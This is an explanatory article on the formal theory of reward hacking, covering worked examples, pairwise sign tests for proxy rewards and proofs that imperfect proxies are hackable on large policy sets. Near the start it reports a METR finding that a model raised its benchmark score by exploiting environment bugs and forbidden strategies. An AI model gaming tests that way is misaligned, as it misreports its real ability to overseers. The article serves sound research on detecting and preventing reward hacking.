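# When Reward Hacking Can Be Ruled Out: Proofs for Large Policy Sets, Finite Policy Sets and Imperfect World Models

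## What it means for a proxy reward to be hackable

Reward hacking is a failure of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. The true reward expresses what the designer wants, but the system optimises a proxy reward, which the designer either writes by hand or trains a second model to estimate. Hacking happens when the system finds behaviour that earns more proxy reward but less true reward. In one well-known case, a boat in a racing game went round in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track.

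The AI evaluation organisation METR (2026) reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes raised its score on a suite of software tasks by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task ruled out. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. For GPT-5.6 Sol, this is about 11.3 hours if METR counts such cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts it as success, though METR considers neither figure robust.

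*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking, in which optimising a proxy reward makes things worse by the standard of the true reward. The definition makes it possible to prove whether this can happen for a given true reward, proxy and set of policies, meaning rules of behaviour that the system might adopt. The answer depends heavily on the policy set.

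### Policies, value and visit counts

The setting is a Markov decision process. At each time step the environment is in one of finitely many states, and the agent chooses one of finitely many actions. A transition model gives the probabilities of the next state for each state and action, and a starting distribution gives the probabilities of the first state. A reward function R assigns a number R(s, a) to taking action a in state s. If the reward also depends on the next state, it can be put in this form by averaging over next states. Skalse and colleagues assume that there are at least two actions and that the agent can reach every state.

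A stationary policy assigns each action a fixed probability in each state. It is deterministic if it always picks the same action in a given state. Because there are finitely many states and actions, there are finitely many deterministic stationary policies. A non-stationary policy can use different probabilities on different visits to the same state. Skalse and colleagues let these probabilities depend on the whole history of states and actions. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), a preprint on the same question about errors in an agent's model of its environment, lets them depend on the time step.

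A reward t steps ahead has weight γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1, so later rewards count for less. The value J(π) of a policy π is the expected discounted sum of the rewards it earns. One policy is better than another under a given reward function if it has a higher value.

Value has a second form, on which most of the proofs rest. The visit count F(s, a) of a policy is the expected discounted number of times that the policy takes action a in state s. Instead of adding up rewards step by step, one can group the steps by the state and action that occur in them:

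J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ]

= Σₛ,ₐ R(s, a) · E[ Σₜ γᵗ · 1(sₜ = s, aₜ = a) ]

= Σₛ,ₐ R(s, a) · F(s, a)

The symbol 1(…) equals 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise, so the expectation in the middle line is the visit count. The regrouping works because R(s, a) is the same number each time the pair (s, a) occurs, so it can be moved outside the expectation.

A policy's value is the sum of rewards weighted by its visit counts, so the policy affects its value only through those counts. Value is therefore linear in visit counts. For example, if one policy's visit counts are halfway between those of two others, its value is halfway between theirs under every reward. Value need not be linear in a policy's action probabilities.

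### A two-state example

The example comes from Skalse and colleagues. It has two states and two actions, each numbered 0 and 1. Action a leads to state a from either state. The agent starts in each state with probability one half, and the discount factor γ is 0.5. The successive steps therefore have weights 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, which sum to 2. The first step accounts for half of that total, and all the later steps together account for the other half.

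There are four deterministic policies. Write πij for the policy that takes action i in state 0 and action j in state 1.

Under π00 the agent always takes action 0. The first step adds 0.5 to the count of (0, 0) and 0.5 to that of (1, 0), because the agent is equally likely to start in either state. It then stays in state 0, which adds the remaining weight of 1 to (0, 0). The counts for π11 are the same with 0 and 1 swapped. Under π01 the agent stays wherever it starts, so (0, 0) and (1, 1) each get half of the total weight of 2. Under π10 it switches state at every step. Since it is equally likely to start in either state, it is equally likely to be in either state at any time, so (0, 1) and (1, 0) get a count of 1 each.

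| Policy | What the agent does | (0,0) | (0,1) | (1,0) | (1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π00 | goes to state 0 and stays | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| π01 | stays where it starts | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| π10 | switches at every step | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| π11 | goes to state 1 and stays | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

Each row sums to 2, which is 1/(1 − γ). Any policy's visit counts in any such environment sum to 1/(1 − γ), because the agent takes exactly one action in one state at each step.

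Averaging the action probabilities of two policies does not necessarily average their visit counts, as π00 and π11 show. The stationary policy whose action probabilities lie halfway between theirs tosses a fair coin at every step, and its visit counts are (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). An agent that tosses the coin at the first step and repeats the resulting action forever has visit counts (0.75, 0.25, 0.25, 0.75), exactly halfway between the rows for π00 and π11. This agent's policy is non-stationary because it randomises only on the first step.

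### Hackable, trivial, equivalent

Two reward functions R1 and R2, with values J1 and J2, are hackable on a policy set if the set contains policies π and π′ with

J1(π) < J1(π′) and J2(π) > J2(π′).

Otherwise they are unhackable. Both inequalities are strict, so two policies that tie under one reward and differ under the other are not evidence of hacking.

Suppose the designer of the two-state system wants the agent to stay in state 1, and the true reward is 1 for action 1 in state 1 and 0 otherwise. An "arrival" proxy gives 1 for any action that leads to state 1, from either state, while a "crossing" proxy gives 1 only for moving from state 0 to state 1. Multiplying each reward by the visit counts gives the values.

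| Policy | True reward | Arrival proxy | Crossing proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| π00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| π01 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| π10 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| π11 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.5 |

The crossing proxy is hackable on these four policies. It ranks π10 above π01, while the true reward ranks π01 above π10, and an agent that maximises the proxy ends up with π10 and a true value of zero. The arrival proxy also disagrees with the true reward, since it ties π01 with π10 and separates π00 from π10, which the true reward ties. But it never reverses the true reward's ranking of two policies, so switching to a policy with a higher arrival proxy never lowers the true value.

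Some unhackable pairs are of little interest. A reward is trivial on a policy set if it gives every policy in the set the same value. Such a reward cannot reverse the true reward's ranking of any two policies, but it also leaves nothing to optimise. Two rewards are equivalent if they rank all the policies in the set identically, including ties, so an equivalent proxy is as good as the true reward for choosing among them. A safe imperfect proxy is unhackable with respect to the true reward but is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. The arrival proxy is a safe imperfect proxy on the four deterministic policies.

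These properties are hard to recognize from the reward function alone. The reward (−0.5, −1.5, 1.5, 0.5), in the column order of the first table, seems to favor some policies over others, but it is trivial because it gives all four policies a value of zero. Adding it to the true reward produces (−0.5, −1.5, 1.5, 1.5), which gives the same reward for leaving state 1 as for staying there but is still equivalent to the true reward. This is an example of potential shaping, a standard way of changing a reward without changing the value of any policy.

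An unhackable proxy is "safe" in that it gives an agent no incentive to reduce true reward, but it may not penalize the agent for doing so. The arrival proxy, for example, gives π01 and π10 the same value, so an agent can drift from π01 to π10 and lose all of its true value without losing any proxy reward.

Whether a proxy is hackable depends on the policy set as much as on the rewards. Adding a fifth stationary policy to the four above makes the arrival proxy hackable. The new policy always takes action 1 in state 0 and takes action 1 with probability 0.6 in state 1, which gives visit counts of (0, 0.75, 0.5, 0.75). Moving to it from π01 raises the arrival proxy from 1 to 1.5 but lowers the true value from 1 to 0.75.

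### Why the definition ignores direction and path

The definition does not specify which of the two rewards is the proxy. Skalse and colleagues concede that this is counter-intuitive, because the worry is only that the true value will fall as the proxy rises. But a definition restricted to policy changes that raise the proxy would cover the same pairs of rewards. Whenever two rewards rank a pair of policies in opposite ways, switching from the policy with the lower proxy value to the other raises the proxy and lowers the true value.

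Unhackability is not transitive. A constant reward is unhackable with respect to every reward, so if unhackability were transitive, no pair of rewards would be hackable. A designer who revises a reward in stages and checks each version only against the previous one therefore has no guarantee that the last version is unhackable with respect to the first.

The definition also does not depend on how optimisation proceeds. Skalse and colleagues define optimisation as a search, such as stochastic gradient descent, that produces a sequence of candidate policies and tends towards higher proxy reward. The search need not reach an optimum, and it may visit the policies in any order. They avoid assumptions about the path because nobody can predict it well. Deep reinforcement learning is poorly understood, its results vary from run to run, and it often settles on policies far from optimal. Better optimisation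 can also change behaviour abruptly. In Half-Cheetah, a standard simulated running task, one group found a cartwheeling gait that beat earlier results by so much that it broke the simulator.

In several experiments, true and proxy reward rose together for a while before the true reward suddenly collapsed. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt built proxies by hand for a range of environments in 2022, and optimising them led to hacking in 5 of 9 settings. A test covering only the policies reached so far would have passed some of those proxies shortly before they failed. A proof of unhackability holds for any training method that stays inside the policy set.

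### Whether the definition is too strict

Because the definition is that general, a single reversed pair of policies anywhere in the set makes a proxy hackable. Skalse and colleagues call the definition "arguably too strict" and say that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022), the shorter workshop version of their paper, lists this strictness as the main limitation. Its example is an agent learning to wash dishes. Some policy available to the agent may solve climate change while leaving the dishes dirty, which makes the proxy hackable, but the agent is very unlikely to find that policy. Simple policies with low proxy reward and high true reward are more of a concern, because an agent could find them early in training and lead the designer to trust the proxy. Further optimisation would then undo the gain. Skalse and colleagues suggest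 that later work should weight reversals by how likely training is to encounter them.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, go further and call the definition "clearly too restrictive", arguing that only a rescaled copy of the true reward can satisfy it. That is roughly right for the set of all stationary policies, but the arrival proxy shows that it is too sweeping for finite sets. Their other objection, which is harder to answer, is that the definition doesn't distinguish a reasonable proxy that breaks down from a reward that was wrong from the start. For example, optimising the true reward with its sign flipped lowers the true reward, but few people would call this hacking, because the flipped reward was never a plausible proxy. The distinction matters more for explaining reward hacking than for ruling it out, since both kinds of reward fail the test and both should.

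The definition of hackability also ignores how much true value is lost. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) object that theoretical results on misspecified objectives typically do not separate suboptimal outcomes from catastrophic ones, and they propose measuring harm against the value that would result if nobody deployed the agent. Their objection applies to hackability too. In the two-state example, the fifth policy lowered the true value from 1 to 0.75, and the definition would treat a fall to zero the same way. Whether 0.75 is a harm or just a smaller benefit depends on what would have happened without the agent, which the definition leaves out. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* acknowledges a similar limitation in its own definition, which it calls "binary and restrictive", and says it is doubtful that small, rare reversals pose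 a meaningful safety concern. There are weaker definitions that account for size or likelihood, but they give weaker guarantees.

One can also keep the strict definition and shrink the policy set. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), which describes the definition as canonical but "particularly strict", applies it to a set of two policies, the optimal policy for the repaired proxy and a fixed reference policy. It proves that the repaired proxy is unhackable on that set. The guarantee does not cover intermediate policies during training, or the final policy if training stops short of the optimum.

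## How to check a proxy against a finite list of policies

A finite list of policies has finitely many pairs to compare, so a designer who knows the transition model and the true reward can calculate whether a proxy is hackable on that list.

### The pairwise sign test

The calculation starts with each policy's visit counts. Write w(s) for the expected discounted number of visits to state s, d₀(s) for the probability of starting in s, and P(s | s′) for the probability that the system moves from s′ to s in one step under the policy. A visit to s either comes at the start or follows a visit to some state one step earlier, so

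w(s) = d₀(s) + γ Σₛ′ P(s | s′) w(s′).

This gives one linear equation per state, and the equations have exactly one solution because γ is less than 1. Multiplying w(s) by the policy's probability of taking action a in state s gives the visit count F(s, a). For π10, the policy that switches state at every step in the two-state example, the equations are w(0) = 0.5 + 0.5·w(1) and w(1) = 0.5 + 0.5·w(0). The solution is w(0) = w(1) = 1, which matches the counts found earlier.

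For each pair of policies π and π′, take the difference d = F(π′) − F(π). Since value is linear in visit counts, π′ is better than π under a reward R by the amount

R · d = Σₛ,ₐ R(s, a) · d(s, a).

For each pair of policies, the check computes this number once with the true reward and once with the proxy. If one result is positive and the other negative, the pair is an instance of hacking. Otherwise the pair passes, even if the policies tie under one or both rewards. The proxy is unhackable on the list if every pair passes.

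The same signs determine the type of each proxy that passes. The proxy is trivial if its differences are all zero, equivalent to the true reward if its signs all match the true reward's, and a safe imperfect proxy otherwise.

A list of n policies has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 4,950 for a list of 100. A designer with one proxy to check doesn't have to compare every pair. They can sort the policies by increasing true value, break ties by increasing proxy value, and check whether the proxy value ever falls along the list. The main obstacle is the length of the list, because an environment has |A|^|S| deterministic policies, where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states. Four actions and ten states give 1,048,576 policies and about 550 billion pairs, and four actions and twenty states give over a trillion policies. Checking every deterministic policy is therefore practical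 only in very small environments. In larger ones, the designer has to check a selection, such as the candidates for deployment, and the result covers only those policies.

It is also natural to check the policies that a training run passes through. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) compares such policies for language models that learn from the verdicts of an automatic checker, called a verifier. The proxy value is the probability that the verifier accepts an answer, and the true value is the probability that the answer is correct. The paper assumes that training follows the exact gradient of the proxy and that the verifier accepts every correct answer. A run then contains a hacking pair if and only if, at some moment, the growing share of wrong answers among accepted ones lowers the true value by more than the rising acceptance rate increases it.

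Moya and colleagues also prove that the true half of this comparison cannot be obtained from the verifier's own records. The training record has the same probability distribution whether or not some of the accepted answers are wrong, so no monitor that relies on it can distinguish the two cases, and somebody has to audit answers for correctness. The pairwise test has the same limitation in general, because it checks a proxy against a true ranking that the designer must get from somewhere else.

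### A cleaning robot

Skalse and colleagues illustrate the test with a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. A reward consists of three non-negative numbers, one per room in that order, and a policy's value is the sum of the numbers for the rooms it cleans. The robot chooses only once, so the list of rooms it cleans is used in place of the visit counts.

The eight policies form 28 pairs, but most need no checking. A room that both policies clean adds the same amount to both values, so it does not affect the difference. If one policy cleans everything the other does and more, neither reward can rank it lower, because no room has a negative reward. This leaves six comparisons between sets of rooms that do not overlap. The table gives the difference in value for each comparison under five rewards.

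| Comparison | [1, 1, 1] | [1, 1, 0] | [1, 0, 0] | [1, 1.5, 2] | [1, 1.5, 3] |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bedroom minus attic | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| kitchen minus attic | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| kitchen minus bedroom | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| bedroom and kitchen minus attic | 1 | 0 | −1 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| attic and kitchen minus bedroom | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| attic and bedroom minus kitchen | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

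Suppose first that the true reward is [1, 1, 1] and the proxy omits one or more rooms. The proxy [1, 1, 0], which omits the kitchen, passes because no row has opposite signs in the two columns. The proxy [1, 0, 0], which also omits the bedroom, fails because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, while the true reward ranks cleaning the two rooms higher.

Now suppose the proxy is [1, 1, 1], so it only counts rooms. It passes if the true reward is [1, 1.5, 2]. If the true reward is [1, 1.5, 3], it fails on the last row, because the kitchen alone is then worth more than the attic and bedroom together, but the proxy gives the two rooms a higher reward.

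Skalse and colleagues conclude that a proxy may omit details as long as the omitted details together matter less than any single detail it keeps. This is a useful rule of thumb but not a reliable test. For example, suppose the true reward for the attic, bedroom and kitchen is [1, 1.1, 0.5] and the proxy is [1, 1.1, 0]. The rule allows the proxy to omit the kitchen, which is worth half as much as the attic and less than half as much as the bedroom. Yet the proxy ranks the bedroom alone (1.1) above the attic and kitchen together (1), while the true reward ranks the attic and kitchen (1.5) above the bedroom (1.1).

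Suppose the proxy copies the true reward for some rooms and gives zero for the rest, and let T be the total true reward of the omitted rooms. The proxy is unhackable exactly when T is no greater than the smallest non-zero gap between two of its values. To see why, suppose the proxy prefers one set of rooms to another by a margin g. Under the true reward, the less preferred set can gain at most T on the preferred set, which happens when it includes every omitted room and the preferred set includes none. The true reward therefore reverses some preference of size g exactly when T is greater than g. If the proxy is [1, 1, 0] and the true reward is [1, 1, 1], the smallest gap and the omitted reward are both 1, so the proxy just passes. If the proxy is [1, 1.1, 0] and the omitted reward is 0.5, the smallest gap is only 0.1, so the proxy fails.

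A cruder proxy can therefore be safer. Against the true reward [1, 1.1, 0.5], the proxy [1, 1, 0] passes although it is less accurate about the bedroom, because it no longer ranks the bedroom and attic against each other. For a proxy that counts three rooms, the condition is that no room is worth more than the other two combined. With the attic at 1 and the bedroom at 1.5, the kitchen can be worth up to 2.5. Neither condition extends to rewards in general, and even for the robot, Skalse and colleagues found no simple rule that would replace comparing sets of rooms.

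### A safe imperfect proxy in the two-state environment

This example uses the two-state environment and the visit counts given earlier for its four deterministic policies. The true reward is (0, 3, 2, 2), with entries for the state-action pairs (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1), in that order. Moving from state 0 to state 1 earns 3, either action in state 1 earns 2, and staying in state 0 earns nothing. The proxy is (0, 3, 2, 1), an example reward from Skalse and colleagues. It gives 1 instead of 2 for staying in state 1 and otherwise matches the true reward.

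| Policy | True reward (0, 3, 2, 2) | Proxy (0, 3, 2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| π00 | 1 | 1 |
| π01 | 2 | 1 |
| π10 | 5 | 5 |
| π11 | 4.5 | 3 |

The true reward ranks the policies π00 < π01 < π11 < π10, and the proxy ranks them π00 = π01 < π11 < π10. The proxy does not distinguish π00 from π01 but ranks every other pair correctly, so it is a safe imperfect proxy on these four policies. It becomes hackable if the agent can also choose its actions at random.

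### The cone of safe proxies

The test checks one proxy at a time, but it can also be used to find all the safe proxies for a given true reward at once. Treat each reward as a point in a space with one coordinate for each combination of state and action. For any pair of policies that the true reward ranks strictly, let d be the visit counts of the better policy minus those of the worse. A proxy R passes on that pair if R · d ≥ 0. The rewards with R · d = 0 form a plane through the origin (a hyperplane when there are more than three coordinates), so the proxies that pass are those on the plane or on the side where R · d > 0.

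A proxy that passes every pair lies on the allowed side of every plane. These sides overlap in a cone, a region that contains every positive multiple of each of its points. The cone also contains the sum of any two of its points, so a weighted average of proxies that each pass against the same true reward also passes. The cone only restates the definition geometrically. Proving that a safe imperfect proxy exists for a given policy set takes a separate theorem.

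In the two-state environment the picture is flat. A ranking depends only on differences in value, and two of them determine the rest:

a = J(π01) − J(π00)

b = J(π10) − J(π00)

Subtracting the visit counts of π00 from those of the other policies gives (−0.5, 0, −0.5, 1) for π01, (−1.5, 1, 0.5, 0) for π10 and (−1.5, 0.5, −0.5, 1.5) for π11. The last vector is 1.5 times the first plus 0.5 times the second. So under every reward, J(π11) − J(π00) = 1.5a + 0.5b, where a = J(π01) − J(π00) and b = J(π10) − J(π00). All six comparisons can therefore be written in terms of a and b. The true reward has a = 1 and b = 4, and the proxy has a = 0 and b = 4.

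| Better policy minus worse | In terms of a and b | True reward | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| π01 − π00 | a | 1 | 0 |
| π10 − π00 | b | 4 | 4 |
| π11 − π00 | 1.5a + 0.5b | 3.5 | 2 |
| π10 − π01 | b − a | 3 | 4 |
| π11 − π01 | 0.5a + 0.5b | 2.5 | 2 |
| π10 − π11 | 0.5b − 1.5a | 0.5 | 2 |

A proxy is unhackable if none of the six expressions is negative for it. The first requires a ≥ 0 and the last requires b ≥ 3a, and the other four follow from these. The cone is thus the wedge

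a ≥ 0 and b ≥ 3a.

The true reward lies inside the wedge and the proxy lies on the edge a = 0.

When the true reward has no ties, as here, the proxy's position relative to the cone determines its type. Inside the cone, every difference is strictly positive, so the proxy is equivalent to the true reward. On the edge, at least one difference is zero and none is negative, so the proxy ties policies that the true reward separates but reverses nothing. This makes it safe and imperfect, except at the corner a = b = 0, where all the differences are zero and the proxy is trivial. Outside the cone, at least one difference is negative, so the proxy is hackable.

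Suppose only the last entry of the reward varies, which gives the proxies (0, 3, 2, x), with a = x − 1 and b = 4. These lie in the wedge when x is from 1 to 7/3. The true reward has x = 2, and any proxy strictly between the limits is equivalent to it. Only the limits themselves give a safe imperfect proxy, with x = 1 tying π00 with π01 and x = 7/3 tying π11 with π10. At x = 0.9, the value of π01 falls to 0.9, below π00's value of 1, and the proxy is hackable. A reward estimated from data would almost never land exactly on an edge, so if the true reward has no ties, the estimate will in practice be either equivalent to it on the list or hackable.

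Ties in the true reward allow more safe proxies. The previous section's true reward, (0, 0, 0, 1), gives π00 and π10 the same value, so that pair imposes no condition and the cone becomes −a ≤ b ≤ a. The true reward is in the middle of the cone, at a = 1 and b = 0. The proxy (0, 0.5, 0, 1) is also inside, at a = 1 and b = 0.5, but isn't equivalent to the true reward because it ranks π10 above π00. Here the safe imperfect proxies fill whole regions of the cone, and a small error in the proxy's entries does not make it hackable.

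The same plane shows which rankings a reward function can express. Each of the six pairs of policies ties along one line through the origin, and the six lines divide the plane into twelve sectors, each with its own strict ranking. Four policies can be ordered in 24 ways, so no reward function produces the other twelve orders, which matches the count Skalse and colleagues report. Each sector has two edges, and one pair ties along each edge, so every expressible ranking has exactly two pairs that a non-trivial safe proxy can tie. For the ranking π00 < π01 < π11 < π10, these are the bottom pair and the top pair. Tying the middle pair would require a + b = 0, which holds in the wedge only at its corner.

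*Sweeps, polytopes, oriented matroids, and allowable graphs of permutations* (Padrol and Philippe, 2021) studies this geometry for any finite set of points. Ranking points by a linear function is equivalent to sweeping a plane across them and noting the order in which it reaches them. Here the points are the policies' visit counts, and the reward sets the direction of the sweep. The planes on which two policies tie cut the space of rewards into cones, one for each strict ranking. Rankings with ties correspond to the faces of those cones.

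The missing rankings matter to a designer because the test uses only the signs of the true differences, so someone who can rank the listed policies directly could run it without a formula for the true reward. But some rankings fit no reward. If π01 and π10 are both better than π00, then a and b are positive, so π11 must also be better than π00, whatever the designer prefers. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar example in which any reward that makes three policies optimal also makes a fourth, unwanted policy optimal. The paper also shows how to check a ranking with a linear program, since each preference between two policies is a linear inequality in the unknown reward entries. The program either finds a reward that satisfies all the preferences or shows that none exists, in time polynomial in the number of preferences.

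## Why every imperfect proxy is hackable on a large policy set

On the four deterministic policies of the two-state environment, the proxy (0, 3, 2, 1) never reverses the ranking under the true reward (0, 3, 2, 2). Once the agent may choose its actions at random, the proxy does reverse some rankings, including that of the following two stationary policies, p and q. Policy p takes action 1 with probability 2/29 in state 0 and always takes action 0 in state 1. Policy q always takes action 0 in state 0 and takes action 1 with probability 8/9 in state 1.

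| Policy | (0,0) | (0,1) | (1,0) | (1,1) | True value | Proxy value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 1.35 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| q | 1.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 1.0 |

An agent that switches from q to p gains 0.4 in proxy value and loses 0.4 in true value.

### How a tie becomes a reversal

The proxy gives π00 and π01 the same value, 1, but their true values are 1 and 2. Policy p is π00 with a small chance of leaving state 0. This raises its proxy value above 1 while its true value stays below 2, so p and π01 are a hacking pair. Any probability of leaving above 0 and below 2/11 has the same effect. A finite policy set can be safe because it may contain no policy this close to π00.

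Skalse and colleagues illustrate the effect with an agent that moves along a line. The true reward is a bell-shaped curve over positions, and the proxy is a coarser version of it, a step function that is high near the peak and low elsewhere. Suppose there are three equally spaced positions: A at the peak, B further down but still on the high step, and C beyond the step's edge. Their true rewards are 1, 0.3 and about 0.01, and their proxy rewards are 1, 1 and 0. An agent at B can stay, or it can move to A or C with equal probability and remain there. Moving yields about 0.5 per step on average under either reward. Staying yields 0.3 under the true reward and 1 under the proxy, so moving is better under the true reward but worse under the proxy.

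In the two-state environment one can work out exactly which proxies survive. The previous section described each reward by two numbers, a = J(π01) − J(π00) and b = J(π10) − J(π00). The proxies that passed on the deterministic policies filled the wedge a ≥ 0, b ≥ 3a. The visit counts of p lie one tenth of the way from those of π00 to those of π10, and the visit counts of q lie eight tenths of the way from those of π00 to those of π01. Adjusting the two probabilities moves these fractions anywhere between 0 and 1. Call them s and t. The first policy is then better than the second by

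s·b − t·a.

The true reward has a = 1 and b = 4. If t/s is slightly below 4, the first policy has the higher true value, so an unhackable proxy needs b ≥ (t/s)·a. If t/s is slightly above 4, the second policy has the higher true value, so the proxy needs b ≤ (t/s)·a. Since t/s can be arbitrarily close to 4 on either side, the wedge shrinks to the single ray b = 4a.

On the deterministic policies, every proxy (0, 3, 2, x) with x strictly between 1 and 7/3 was equivalent to the true reward. Now only the proxy with x = 2 is. At x = 1.9, for example, the policies with s = 0.2 and t = 0.84 have true values of 1.8 and 1.84 but proxy values of 1.8 and about 1.76, so the proxy reverses their order, though by a small margin.

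### Mixing the best policy with the worst

Skalse and colleagues give a short proof that the same result holds for non-stationary policies in every environment. Suppose R1 and R2 are unhackable and non-trivial on the set of all non-stationary policies. We need to show that they are equivalent.

Some policy π* is best under both rewards. To find it, choose a policy with the highest value under R2 from those that are best under R1. If any policy beat this one under R2, it would have to be worse under R1, and the two policies would make the rewards hackable. By the same reasoning, some policy π⊥ is worst under both.

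Now let πλ be the policy that tosses a weighted coin before the first step, then follows π* throughout with probability λ and π⊥ throughout otherwise. Its value under either reward is

Jᵢ(πλ) = λ·Jᵢ(π*) + (1 − λ)·Jᵢ(π⊥).

An expectation over a coin toss is a weighted average, so the value under each reward is linear in λ. The mixing proof does not use the separate fact that value is linear in visit counts. Neither reward is trivial, so both values rise strictly as λ goes from 0 to 1.

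Every policy π therefore has the same R1 value as exactly one mixture, πα, and the same R2 value as exactly one mixture, πβ. Suppose α < β, and let m be the weight halfway between them. Then

J1(π) = J1(πα) < J1(πm) and J2(π) = J2(πβ) > J2(πm),

so π and πm are a hacking pair, which contradicts the assumption. The case α > β fails in the same way, so α = β for every policy. Both rewards rank policies by this one number, and they are equivalent.

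With the true reward and proxy from the two-state example, π10 is the best policy under both, with a value of 5, and π00 is the worst, with a value of 1. π01 has a true value of 2, which gives α = 0.25, and a proxy value of 1, which gives β = 0. The halfway mixture follows π10 with probability 0.125 and has a value of 1.5 under both rewards, so it is better than π01 under the proxy but worse under the true reward.

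### Why stationary policies need another proof

A mixture of two stationary policies is usually not stationary, and averaging their action probabilities does not reproduce it, as with the coin-tossing agents in the first section. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a hallway, where mixing "always go left" with "always go right" takes the agent to one end or the other, while the averaged policy makes it wander between them. The averaged policy can't replace πλ because its value need not be the average of the two original policies' values.

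Let F be the mixture's visit counts and w(s) its expected discounted number of visits to state s. The stationary policy that takes action a in state s with probability F(s, a)/w(s) has the same visit counts as the mixture, and hence the same value under every reward. For the equal mixture of π00 and π11, this policy stays in its current state with probability 3/4. Replacing the mixture with this policy extends the mixing proof to the set of all stationary policies.

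However, a smaller policy set may not contain the substitute. Suppose the designer allows only policies that, in each state, give some action a probability of at least 0.9. This set includes π00 and π11 but not the policy that stays with probability 3/4. To cover such sets, a proof has to work with whatever small region of policies the set contains.

### From action probabilities to visit counts

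A stationary policy has |S|(|A| − 1) free action probabilities, because the probabilities in each state must sum to 1. A set of stationary policies is open if every sufficiently small change to these probabilities turns any policy in the set into another policy in the set. A policy set is large if it contains an open set. Every policy in an open set gives every action a positive probability, since a small change could make a zero probability negative.

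The theorem needs a lemma: the visit counts of an open set of policies also form an open set, in a flat space with the same number of dimensions. Visit counts have |S||A| entries, but they satisfy one equation for each state. With T(s | s′, a′) for the probability of moving to s after taking action a′ in s′, the previous section's equation for w(s) becomes

Σₐ F(s, a) = d₀(s) + γ Σₛ′,ₐ′ T(s | s′, a′)·F(s′, a′).

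The equations are independent, because keeping only one action per state reduces them to the equations for w(s), which have exactly one solution. So the visit counts lie in a flat space of |S||A| − |S| = |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions. In the two-state environment this space is a plane, which is why two numbers were enough to describe a ranking.

Different policies in an open set also have different visit counts. Each of these policies takes every action with positive probability, and every state is reachable, so w(s) is positive everywhere. The formula π(a | s) = F(s, a)/w(s) then recovers the policy from its counts. The formula fails for a policy that never reaches some state, because changing the policy's behavior there doesn't change its visit counts.

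Skalse and colleagues finish with a theorem of topology called invariance of domain. Under this theorem, a continuous one-to-one map from an open subset of n-dimensional space into n-dimensional space has an open image. The recovery formula also shows directly that the image is open. Take the visit counts of a policy in the open set and any nearby point in the flat space. The entries of that point are still positive, so the formula turns it into a policy with exactly those visit counts. This policy is close to the original one, so it lies in the open set.

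### The proof for large sets

The main theorem of Skalse and colleagues states that if two rewards are unhackable and non-trivial on a large policy set, they are equivalent on it. Its only condition on the transition model is the standing assumption that every state is reachable.

Let R1 and R2 be two such rewards, and let π and π′ be policies in the set that tie under R1. We only need to show that they also tie under R2, because the same argument with the rewards exchanged then shows that R1 and R2 have exactly the same ties. Their orderings of the policies could then differ only if they ranked some pair in strictly opposite ways, which unhackability excludes.

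The first step moves the comparison into the open part of the set, since π and π′ may lie far from it. Write f and f′ for their visit counts, and choose any policy in the open part, with visit counts f₀. Then go a small fraction η of the way from f₀ towards each of the two:

g = f₀ + η(f − f₀)

g′ = f₀ + η(f′ − f₀)

By the lemma, if η is small enough, g and g′ are the visit counts of two policies σ and σ′ in the open part. The difference g′ − g equals η(f′ − f). Value is linear in visit counts, so for both rewards

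Jᵢ(σ′) − Jᵢ(σ) = η·(Jᵢ(π′) − Jᵢ(π)).

Because of linearity, the new pair is a scaled-down copy of the old one, with the same ties and rankings.

Again by linearity, the points in the flat space where R1 gives the same value as at g form a hyperplane H1, with one dimension fewer than the flat space. (If R1 gave every point the same value, it would be trivial, which the theorem excludes.) R2 gives a hyperplane H2 through g in the same way. Suppose H1 and H2 differ. They cut the space around g into four regions, and in one of these R1 gives a higher value than at g while R2 gives a lower one. This region comes arbitrarily close to g, so it contains the visit counts of some policy in the open part. That policy and σ are a hacking pair. Since R1 and R2 are unhackable, H1 and H2 must be the same hyperplane.

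Because π and π′ tie under R1, so do σ and σ′, which puts g′ on H1. Therefore g′ is also on H2, and σ and σ′ tie under R2. By linearity, J2(π′) − J2(π) is 1/η times J2(σ′) − J2(σ), which is zero. So π and π′ tie under R2 as well.

All three uses of linearity require the two rewards to share one set of visit counts, which they do because they share a transition model. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* recovers the theorem without requiring shared visit counts.

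### Which policy sets are large

The set of all stationary policies is large. It contains, for example, every policy close to the one that takes all actions with equal probability.

Excluding bad policies, on the grounds that a competent learning algorithm will not settle on them, still leaves a large set. Suppose the set consists of all policies whose value is within ε of the best, for some ε > 0. Adding a little random exploration to an optimal policy gives another policy in the set, provided the exploration lowers the value by less than ε. Value varies continuously with the action probabilities, so every policy close enough to this one is also in the set. The set is therefore large however small ε is, whether the true reward or the proxy defines "best".

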